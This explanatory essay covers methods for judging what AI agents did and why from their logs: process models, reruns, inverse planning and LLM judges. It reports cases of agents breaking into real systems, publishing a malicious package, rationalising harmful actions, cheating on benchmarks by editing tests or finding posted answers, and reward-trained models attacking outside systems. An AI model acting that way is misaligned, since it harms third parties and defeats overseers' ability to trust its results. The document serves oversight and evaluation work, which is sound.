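In *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013) distinguish three sets of behaviour: what the model allows, what the log contains, and what the underlying system can produce. For an AI agent, the system would be the agent together with its tools, instructions and surroundings. A path that is in the model but not in the log may be one the system could produce but hasn't yet, or one it would never produce. Even a perfect measure of precision would not distinguish between these two cases. Buijs and colleagues point out that the system's behaviour is generally unknown and can change over time.

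A reviewer therefore has to distinguish what the agent did from what it might do. In the example, the claim that the agent read credentials and then uploaded a file is false. The claim that it might do so one day could be true, but the merged graph is poor evidence for it.

### What logs alone cannot settle

A theorem from Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* is sometimes relevant here. It concerns a learner that receives sequences one at a time from an unknown set. The learner eventually sees every sequence in the set and never sees one from outside it. After each sequence, it guesses what the whole set is. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that if a collection of sets contains every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on every set in the collection.

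The proof uses an adversary who chooses the order of the sequences. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set. The adversary picks an infinite set and repeats one of its sequences until the learner guesses that this sequence is the whole set. The learner must eventually guess this, because the set might contain only that sequence. The adversary then adds a second sequence and repeats the two until the learner guesses exactly those two, then adds a third, and so on. Every sequence in the infinite set eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess, so it fails on the infinite set.

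This theorem applies to behaviour graphs, because a graph without loops allows a finite set of sequences and a graph with a loop can allow an infinite one. Agents' logs also match Gold's setting in that they contain only positive examples. As van der Aalst points out in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, nobody ever observes an impossible sequence. So no method that reads only logs can be guaranteed to find the exact set of possible paths for every agent.

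The theorem applies less widely than it may seem to. ATLAS ended each run after at most 20 turns, so a fixed list of labels allows only finitely many sequences. A learner that always guesses exactly what it has seen so far would then eventually reach the right answer, although nothing would indicate when it had done so. Gold's learner also does not use frequencies. If runs are independent and the agent doesn't change, frequencies are evidence about what is missing as well as what is present. Mao and colleagues' success with the simulated slot machine depended on frequencies.

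Gold's result does not justify the false path in the credentials example either. The logs are enough to establish that no recorded run took that path, but the graph lost this information when it joined the two kinds of run. For agents that run on language models, it may also be more useful to ask how often paths occur than which paths are possible, because these models usually choose their output partly at random and few sequences are strictly impossible.

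### Labels and sentences that overgeneralise

The same error can arise when actions are labelled, before anyone builds a graph. If opening any file is labelled READ, the two kinds of run become "READ, run tests, commit" and "READ, run tests, upload". A model can match these labels perfectly, with fitness and precision both at 1.0. More runs wouldn't help, as with the identical symbols in the slot-machine test.

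A false statement appears when someone translates the labels back into concrete actions. A reviewer who knows that the agent sometimes reads credentials might assume that the READ before an upload was a read of credentials. Software can make the same mistake. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store the frequent commands for each of their action categories, so that a path of labels can become a list of commands for another agent to try. If a program chose a typical command for each label separately, it could combine commands from different runs. This is acceptable for advice, where a bad suggestion wastes a step. In a report on an agent's conduct, it would be a false accusation, because no run contains the resulting sequence.

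Prose can overgeneralise even when no model or labels are involved. The sentence "In these runs, the agent read credentials, ran tests and uploaded files" is true of the 100 runs as a group, but most people would read it as describing a single run. A better version would be, "The agent read credentials in 50 runs and uploaded a file in the other 50. It never did both in the same run."

Numbers also disappear as a text gets shorter. "In 3 of 20 runs, the agent edited a test" easily becomes "the agent sometimes edits tests", and then "the agent edits tests". The last version omits the 17 runs in which the agent did not edit a test, and its present tense extends a finding about 20 past runs to all future ones. Even the original count gives an imprecise estimate of how often the agent does this. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 38%.

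There is good evidence that language models make this kind of change when they summarise research papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The changes they looked for included turning a result about the people in a study into a general claim, and a past-tense finding into a present-tense one. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts did, even when prompted for accuracy. Three models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones.

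The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, although Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their own sample tended to do worse. Agent logs also differ from research papers, which usually include explicit limits on their claims that a summary can keep or drop. If something happened in only 3 runs out of 20, that count isn't in any of the logs, so whoever writes the summary has to work it out. Having to count could make overgeneralisation more likely, but nobody seems to have measured it in summaries of many agent logs.

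Explaining a model of behaviour in writing adds a further risk. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) had a language model explain process models learned from simulated factory logs. A second language model graded the explanations against the process model learned from the full log. Explanations based on 100,000 events or more averaged about 8 out of 10.

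These grades do not measure whether the explanations accurately described the logs. Van Oerle and colleagues acknowledge that their discovery method may produce a process model that allows more behaviour than the logs contain. If the model includes a path that never occurred in the logs, an explanation that describes this path still matches the standard it is graded against. They suggest that future work should also score how well the described paths fit and penalise invented activities. Such a check would need to use the logs as well as the process model.

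### Why generalise at all?

Reporting only the sequences in the logs avoids false paths altogether. The usual objection is that such a model predicts nothing, because it rules out any run that does not exactly repeat an earlier one, and long agent runs almost never do. Among the 1,391 compensation requests, three of the 21 sequences occurred only once. Someone who had stopped after 1,000 requests would probably have missed a few sequences and would have been wrong to conclude that they could not happen.

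Sticking closely to the observations can also produce false rules. Van der Aalst gives the example of ten throws of a die: 4, 5, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3. Every even number here is followed by an odd one, and a model that allowed only what occurred in these throws would make this coincidence a rule. Similarly, a model that keeps the two kinds of run apart after eight of each would imply that the agent always commits after reading credentials, a much stronger claim than eight runs can support.

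A learned model that includes behaviour that never occurred can still be useful. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used their learned models to guide smaller language models through the same security tests. One smaller language model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help and in 23 of 60 when software used the learned model to suggest one step at a time. The software also steered the agent away from repetition and dead ends, so the learned model may not account for all of the improvement. A few false paths do little harm for this purpose, because an agent that follows one quickly finds that it doesn't work.

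When a reviewer is establishing what an agent did, the list of observed sequences is the correct standard, and any other path needs a clear label as a hypothesis. The objection is valid for prediction, which is a different task. Problems begin when one graph is used for both and readers can't tell which paths were observed.

### Checking a path before reporting it

The most direct remedy is to search the raw logs for every reported path. For "read credentials, run tests, upload a file", a program looks for runs that contain these actions in this order, and a reviewer opens one of the matches. If there are no matches, the path should not appear in an account of what happened. The search has to use the original entries instead of general labels such as "READ", because a search for "READ, run tests, upload" would return 50 runs. It should also allow other steps in between, since an agent could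 read a hundred files between the credentials and the upload.

Replaying every path in a large model is impossible. A graph with 20 successive two-way choices allows more than a million paths, and a loop makes the number infinite. A reviewer can instead list the escaping edges rather than reduce them to a score. Any sequence that the model allows but the logs lack must diverge from the observed runs, either at an escaping edge or by stopping where no run stopped. In the credentials example, the two escaping edges are the upload after credentials and the commit after documentation. Real collections of logs would produce a very long list because nearly every run is unique, but a reviewer could limit it to sensitive actions such as uploads and deletions.

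Showing supporting counts helps only if they are counts of whole paths. In the merged graph, the arrows from credentials to tests and from tests to upload each have a count of 50. Both counts are correct, but together they make the false path look well supported. The count for the complete path is 0 of 100.

Counts on arrows can also be wrong once an analyst has simplified the graph. In van der Aalst's simulation, confirmation followed the request at some point in all 10,000 cases, but one commercial tool's simplified graph showed this for only 2,530. The tool counted only the cases where confirmation came immediately after the request. He also shows that many tools hide rare actions without recalculating the arrows around them. If half of the cases go a, b, c and half go a, c, hiding b should leave an arrow from a to c that counts all of the cases, but most commercial tools show only half.

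A standard way to check a model's predictions is to learn the model from some of the logs and test it on the rest, which are held out. Checking only whether the held-out runs fit the model won't reveal the false paths, because new runs of the same two kinds fit the merged graph perfectly. Comparing predicted frequencies with observed ones works much better. The merged graph gives the two false paths a combined probability of one half, so if the graph were correct, the chance that neither appeared in ten held-out runs would be about one in a thousand. The test is weaker when the model's probability is spread over many paths. If a false path has a predicted rate of 1%, rejecting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 held-out runs in which the path never appears.

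Van der Aalst considers held-out logs suitable for judging a discovery algorithm but not a particular model, for which the analyst would want to use every available log. He is surely right about accounts of past behaviour, because a reviewer who sets aside half of the logs might miss the only run in which something happened.

Giving the model a longer history removes the false path. If each state covers the last two actions, "tests after credentials" and "tests after documentation" are different states. But two actions are enough only because the example is short. If ten steps separated the credentials from the upload, each state would have to cover at least the last eleven actions. With five labels, there are almost 49 million possible histories of that length, and hardly any would occur often enough to estimate what comes next.

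It is more practical to record a condition in each state, as in the earlier test-repair example. Here the condition would be whether the agent has already read credentials, which at most doubles the number of states. Some process-mining notations can express such links between distant steps. The analyst still has to decide which facts to record, and an unexpected kind of misconduct may depend on a fact that was left out.

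Of these remedies, only new runs can test whether the agent would take the unobserved path. If the evaluators can restore the situation in which the agent has read the credentials and has just run the tests, they can let it continue from there many times without repeating the whole run. According to the merged graph, half of these continuations should lead to an upload, so ten without one would be strong evidence that the graph is wrong. The restored situation has to match the original closely, including the agent's earlier messages and the version of the language model. An upload in a new run shows that the agent is capable of it, but evaluators still need the original log to establish whether the agent uploaded the file in the earlier run.

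### When a behaviour is absent from the logs

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent never does something because no log contains it. If an agent does something in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no case in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.0295. Zero cases in 100 runs are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, a company that starts 1,000 runs a day could see the behaviour about 30 times daily.

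If a behaviour appears in none of n runs, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a case.

The number of runs in this formula has to be the number that could have shown the behaviour. In the credentials example, none of the 100 runs combined credentials with an upload, so the rate across all runs could be as high as 3%. But only 50 of those runs involved credentials, so the rate of uploads after the agent has read them could be as high as about 6%.

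The runs also need to be independent and typical of how people will use the agent. If an evaluator ran ten tasks ten times each, and the agent behaves much the same way each time it gets the same task, the hundred runs provide little more evidence than ten would, and the limit is closer to 26%. The limit also applies only to the agent that produced the logs, so an update to the model, the instructions or the tools may make the earlier runs irrelevant.

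## Can a log show why the agent acted as it did?

The right response to an agent editing its tests depends on why it does so, which a count of the edits does not explain. If the expected value in the date-test log was wrong, the developer only has to check the correction. If the agent would have made the test pass by any available means, the developer should also stop trusting its other passing tests.

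### The same actions, different aims

One sign that an agent is aiming for a particular result is that it tries another route when the first one fails. In the date-test log, the agent turned to the test after its source edit failed, so it was evidently trying to get the test to pass. But it may have wanted only that, or it may have been using the test to check that the code was right.

An agent can run the same command for different reasons. The agent ran the same test at steps 2 and 7, presumably to see the fault the first time and to confirm the repair the second. A reader can infer these reasons only from where each command appears in the log, because the text of the two commands is identical.

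Three explanations therefore remain open for step 6: the agent corrected a wrong value, misunderstood the date, or wanted a pass regardless.

The question of aims also arises in much more serious cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal the solutions to a security benchmark, which is a claim about why they acted as well as what they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, later examined both the agents' reasoning and their actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

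### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, reverse this to model how people infer someone's goal from their actions. For each candidate goal, the observer asks how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as it did, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation).

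The first term on the right is the likelihood. The second is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1 across all candidate goals.

Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how agents choose their actions. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually, but not always, takes the most efficient route to its goal. A parameter β controls how strictly it does so. The higher β is, the more strongly a detour counts as evidence against a goal, because the detour is less likely to be noise.

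In one experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and at various points rated how likely it was to be heading for each. In one maze, the dot had to go around a wall to reach goal A or goal B. People rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall, because the shortest routes to both were the same up to there. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people rated B much less likely as soon as the dot started going around the wall instead of through the gap.

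The same reasoning works for agents' logs. If an agent could have opened a specification but didn't, that is evidence about its aim, provided the reviewer knows the file was available. A list of the agent's actions usually won't show which files were available.

Baker and colleagues tested versions of a model of how people infer an agent's goal from its actions in simple mazes. The version that best matched people's judgements allowed the goal to change along the way. The experiment did not test whether the same method would correctly identify an AI agent's aims. Baker and colleagues call the general problem "ill-posed", meaning that the actions alone do not determine the answer. Their model also assumes that the agent knows its surroundings fully, so it cannot represent an agent that acts on a false belief.

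### Plan recognition

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to get the likelihoods from ordinary planning software. For each goal G, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

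The likelihood is one half when the two plans have equal cost, and it falls as the observed actions become a higher-cost way to reach the goal.

In their example, an agent crosses a grid by a slightly wasteful route. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. After six moves, the observed path adds 3.17 to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching goal C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.30, so C is about 7.5 times as probable as A if the priors are equal. The agent was actually heading for a third goal, E, which became clearly the most probable only after step 11.

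Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of planning problem. One was modelled on computer intrusions and had 15 possible goals. With an exact planner and only a tenth of the intruder's actions, the method always ranked the true goal first, though usually tied with another. Across all six kinds, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in at least 75% of cases with a tenth of the actions, and in every case with half of them.

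These results come from favourable conditions. The true goal was always on the list, the effects of each action were certain, and both the agent and the observer knew the starting situation. An agent that runs on a language model may not know any of this, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much effort it takes such an agent to open another file.

### Step 6 as a calculation

Suppose a reviewer considers two explanations for the edit to the test. Before looking at the log, they assign a prior of 0.8 to the agent correcting a wrong expected value and 0.2 to it only wanting the test to pass. They then see in the log that the agent edited the test without reading the specification. They judge that an agent correcting a real mistake would do this with probability 0.1, and an agent that only wanted a pass would do it with probability 0.6.

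Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. One omission by the agent has therefore raised the probability of the second explanation from 0.2 to 0.12 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.6.

The reviewer made up all four of these numbers, and other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| Assumptions | Probability of "make the test pass regardless" |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 |
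| Its prior is 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Agents correcting real mistakes skip the specification with probability 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Both changes | 0.10 |
| A third explanation, "misunderstood the date", is on the list | 0.43 |

The last row moves 0.2 of prior probability from the first explanation to the third. The third has a likelihood of 0.5, since an agent that is confidently wrong has little reason to look anything up. No explanation then has a probability as high as one half. If the third explanation is left off the list, its share goes to the other two, because the probabilities must add up to 1, and nothing in the calculation shows that an explanation is missing.

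More evidence of the same kind can create false confidence. If the agent edits a second test without reading the specification, applying the rule again raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. This is correct only if the two omissions are independent given the agent's aim. If this agent hardly ever reads specifications, whatever its aim, the second omission adds almost nothing, and the first was weak evidence too.

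A company could replace the guess of 0.1 with a measurement by giving the agent tasks with tests that are known to be wrong and counting how often it edits them without reading the specification. The figure of 0.6 is harder to improve, because nobody can prepare a set of runs in which the agent is known to be trying only to get a pass. The calculation is still useful for showing a reviewer what to check next, which here is the specification, because it would establish whether the expected value was wrong.

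### Written reasoning as evidence

A log that contains the agent's reasoning can reveal beliefs and rejected options that the actions don't show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

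In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, the model's reasoning shows that it realised this could do harm. It judged that publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. A reader who saw only its actions might conclude that it hadn't realised the package could do harm.

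The model may have sincerely concluded that nothing was real and gone ahead for that reason, or it may have been set on completing the task and found a belief that allowed it to continue. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "motivated reasoning" among the problems behind the incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If that is right, the model's drive to complete the task led to the stated belief, and a reviewer would be wrong to treat that belief as the cause of the action.

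Asking the model afterwards doesn't establish why it acted either. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a machine that belonged to an outside organisation. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered the possibility that the machine belonged to an outside organisation in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but still treated it as part of the exercise. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party. These answers broadly agree with the reasoning but omit the brief doubt. The model also wrote them after the event, so they aren't a record of what led to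 the attack.

The model's actions were arguably more informative. After accidentally making the task impossible, it tried to leave the exercise eight times before the attack. Anthropic mentions these attempts when explaining why this incident concerns it less than the others.

The agent's written reasoning enters the same calculation as any other evidence. Before it is considered, "make the test pass regardless" has a probability of 0.6. Suppose an agent correcting a mistake would write, "The expected value is off by one day," with probability 0.7, and one that only wanted a pass would write it with probability 0.35. If the agent writes this, the 0.6 falls to 0.43. If it instead writes, "I'll change the test so that it passes," and the respective probabilities are 0.01 and 0.2, the 0.6 rises to 0.97. An admission is stronger evidence than a justification because fewer aims would lead an agent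 to write it.

Language models that read logs may give too much weight to the agents' justifications. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the AI analysis in METR's Hugging Face investigation as "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. Reasoning that looks harmless should reassure a reviewer less when it comes from such a model than from an earlier one. An agent could also write its reasoning to suit whoever will read it.

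### Restarting the agent from its log

A reviewer can test an explanation by restarting the agent from a point in its log with one thing changed. For the date-test log, the procedure might be as follows:

1. Restore the files and messages as they were after step 5.
2. Let the agent continue 30 times with nothing changed, and count the runs in which it edits the test.
3. Add a passage from the specification that confirms the expected value, and let the agent continue another 30 times.
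4. Compare the two counts.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because the original run alone can't show whether the agent edits the test nearly every time or only rarely.

Suppose the agent edits the test in 18 of the 30 unchanged reruns and in 6 of the 30 with the specification. The difference is 40 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 17 to 63. Thirty reruns of each kind are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

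Docent, a tool for analysing agents' logs from the research organisation Transluce, supports experiments of this kind by letting users change the agent's behaviour or its environment and see what happens. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to find problems such as faulty tasks and unexpected behaviour. In the InterCode security tasks, Docent showed that the agent was trying to use software packages that were not installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, eliminating about 30% of the failures. Someone who saw only the original scores would have attributed those failures to a lack of skill.

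The software that runs the agent limits which experiments are possible. Dreadnode, a security company, lists four kinds of rerun in the documentation for its tool.

| Kind of rerun | What the reviewer can change | Do the agent's tools run? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one reply | Nothing | No |
| Repeat one reply with edited input | Earlier text or tool results | No |
| Repeat the whole session | Nothing | Yes |
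| Continue from a chosen point | The prompt only | Yes |

With this tool, a reviewer who edits the result of step 5 gets only the agent's next reply. If the agent replies that it wants to read the source again, the reviewer doesn't learn whether it would have edited the test after that. The first two kinds also work only if the software saved the exact requests it sent to the model, which an ordinary log may not include.

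### Many small experiments

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this approach with a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and uses a model to pick out unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples again and measures the change in how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

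In one case, a coding error by Gemma, a Google model, was explained as the result of misleading parameter names in a function. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which an experiment can check. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as facts, not the written explanations, because many of the explanations probably leave out important details or are partly wrong.

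An investigator who tests 15 edits that have no real effect, and accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, has a 54% chance of at least one false discovery. An investigator who finds a promising edit this way should repeat that experiment with new samples.

The researchers also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace the experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. With any of three such tools, it predicted no better than it did from the transcript alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may do better on more elaborate misconduct. Nobody has yet shown this with a comparable test.

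This result matters because developers use these tools to support claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model thought its workaround for a permission was legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it thought the workaround illegitimate. A rerun can test that directly by making clear that the workaround is forbidden.

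### What a rerun leaves open

Reruns show how the agent tends to behave in a situation and whether a change makes a difference, but they can't fully establish why the original run went as it did. In the invented example, the agent edits the test in 60% of unchanged reruns and 20% of those with the specification. Out of every 100 unchanged reruns, 60 contain the edit, and the agent would have made it even with the specification in at most 20 of these. In at least 40 of the 60, the agent would not have made the edit if it had seen the specification. If the percentages are exact, the probability that this was true of the original run is between 67% and 100%, and more reruns would not narrow that range.

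The change may also do more than the reviewer intended. A passage from the specification gives the agent the right date, but the agent might also infer from it that somebody cares about the date and will check it. Changing the agent's reasoning is even harder. If a reviewer deletes the sentence "I could just change the test", the agent may write the same idea again a few lines later, so deleting the sentence once can make it look less important than it was.

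If the agent edits the test in 60% of reruns without the specification and 20% with it, the drop doesn't show what the agent was aiming for. An honest agent would stop editing the test once it saw that the expected value was right, but an agent that only wanted a pass might also stop, because the edit had become harder to defend. The 20% of reruns in which the agent still edits the test are more revealing, since those edits are difficult to explain as honest corrections.

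The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in a security evaluation by AISI. Newer models behaved better, but a lower count is compatible with both better training and awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement.

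### Tracing an aim back to training

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, the central questions are which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

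Some of METR's questions are about the incident itself, such as how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Only the last clearly requires reruns. Other questions are about the model's history, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, or about whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause.

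Investigators cannot answer the questions about training from any log of the incident, so METR asks for much wider access. Investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablations, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and check whether it still misbehaves.

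ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic ran an experiment in the opposite direction, deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack outside systems and change its own reward function. The same model behaved less dangerously before this training. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that this caused the Claude incidents, and Anthropic doesn't consider it the only cause.

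By October 2026, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although the companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

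## How accurately do language models read logs for people?

The kind of investigation METR proposes starts after someone notices an incident. To find incidents among thousands of logs, evaluators increasingly rely on LLM judges. These judges can be nearly perfect on simple questions, such as whether an agent refused a task, but they do much worse when they have to search a long session for the decision a developer would want to check.

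### What a judge receives and returns

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical design. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that evaluates AI models. Its judges look for agents that cheat in evaluations, and each judge receives a prompt with three parts:

- a rubric, which lists the known kinds of cheating for that evaluation, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and adds an "other" category
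- the log, with the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results
- facts about the task, such as whether the agent passed and what the intended solution was

The judge lists the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages for each. Three models judge every log separately, and CAISI counts a detection if their average confidence is at least 5.

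A rubric for the date-test log might define "alters a test" as changing an expected value after a failed run, unless the specification supports the change. A judge could then return "alters a test, confidence 6, step 6". Without the specification, the judge could not determine whether the exception applies.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, judges struggled to tell from a log whether the agent had succeeded, and they raised false alarms about legitimate solutions. They became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Stating the rules more clearly in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms. Companies seldom have an intended solution for their agents' everyday work, so their judges will probably make more mistakes than CAISI's did.

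### A procedure in seven stages

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other organisations published a guide called *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. It describes how to build and check a judge, and its running example is a set of cybersecurity tests in which an agent scored lower than expected.

1. Define the purpose. Here it was to find out whether the scores could be trusted.
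2. Put the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs. This left 1,247 logs from four models.
3. Read some of the logs. In several, the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous".
4. Turn the general question into signals that a log can contain.
5. Build the judge.
6. Validate it against labels from people.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the tasks that agents refused.

The fourth stage replaces a question like "Why did the agent fail?" with something a judge can look for. Examples are a direct refusal, which contains words such as "I'm not able to", and an indirect one, in which the agent drifts into unrelated activity. The researchers first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals but missed those phrased differently.

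The researchers then defined four categories for the judge: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In a partial refusal, the agent objects but still makes meaningful progress. The judge had to read the whole log, because stopping at the first refusal would have misclassified agents that later complied. In an early trial, the judge sometimes continued the security task instead of grading the log, until the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

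The guide also recommends that judges explain their answer before giving a grade and cite the relevant part of the log, because judges sometimes report things that aren't there. It acknowledges that its advice comes mostly from informal experience, and it calls for systematic research.

To validate a judge, people label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing the judge's answers. The sample should cover every category and include logs that the judge did not flag, so that people can find what it missed. If the question is subjective, several people need to label each log. If the judge's underlying model changes, people need to validate the judge again.

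On 400 labelled logs, the refusal judge detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 and chose the correct one of four categories 99.0% of the time. But a single researcher had labelled the logs, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. After reviewing the results, the researchers broadened "indirect refusal" to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, then reran the judge on the validation set. Because they changed the definition after seeing the results, an independent test would require newly labelled logs.

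Good results on refusals also don't carry over to other questions. The judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check agents' claims agreed with hand coding only slightly more often than expected by chance.

### Searching and clustering with Docent

Transluce's tool Docent lets users run such judges without building their own software. As Transluce's *Search and Clustering* explains, the user writes a rubric for the behaviour of interest. A judge applies it to the logs, and the tool can cluster the results. Citations in the results link to the log.

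Transluce now recommends a different workflow, in which the user's coding agent writes a plan for the analysis. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one step might be to check each log separately for whether the logged agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A later step groups the answers by cause.

As with a merged summary, the second step can't recover a detail that the first step left out. The evidence links have a similar limit. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, each step can cite only what it received directly, so a reader may have to trace a claim in the final report back through the plan to the original log entries.

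An open-ended search can still find behaviour that no one would think to put in a rubric. In one log that Transluce highlights, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and started writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

### Cheating in CAISI's evaluations

In December 2025, CAISI reported what its judges had found in logs from earlier evaluations. People confirmed each successful case.

| Evaluation | What the agent did | Cases found |
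|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | Found the answer in a solution posted online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software faults | Read a newer version of the code that contained the repair | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the required damage without using the specified weakness | Several, from at least five models |

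In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

Failed attempts to cheat, which can't be seen from the scores alone, were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none ever guessed correctly. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests, sometimes to change the expected output, as at step 6 of the date-test log. This didn't help because the scoring software restores the original tests before grading.

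CAISI warns that its judges may have missed cases, so the counts are not rates of cheating. The counts also can't be used to compare models fairly, because some models made more attempts at the tasks than others.

CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" judges that flagged too much, then had people review the flags and refined the rubric. It later contributed several of its practices to the seven-stage guide, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Overzealous judges are a sensible starting point for a few hundred logs, but when there are many more logs and the behaviour is rare, reviewing the false alarms takes a lot of time.

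### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a company has 100,000 logs and 100 of them contain the behaviour it is looking for. Its judge finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are right, or about 4%. In general, if a share π of the logs contain the behaviour, the judge finds a share r of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

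share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is very small, even a low f produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The usual way of validating a judge hides this problem. A random sample of 200 logs would probably contain no cases, so evaluators assemble a sample of, say, 100 cases and 100 clean logs. The same judge would flag 90 of the cases and 2 of the clean logs, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. Evaluators can use this sample to measure r, but they then have to recalculate the share of correct alarms for the rate of cases they expect in real use.

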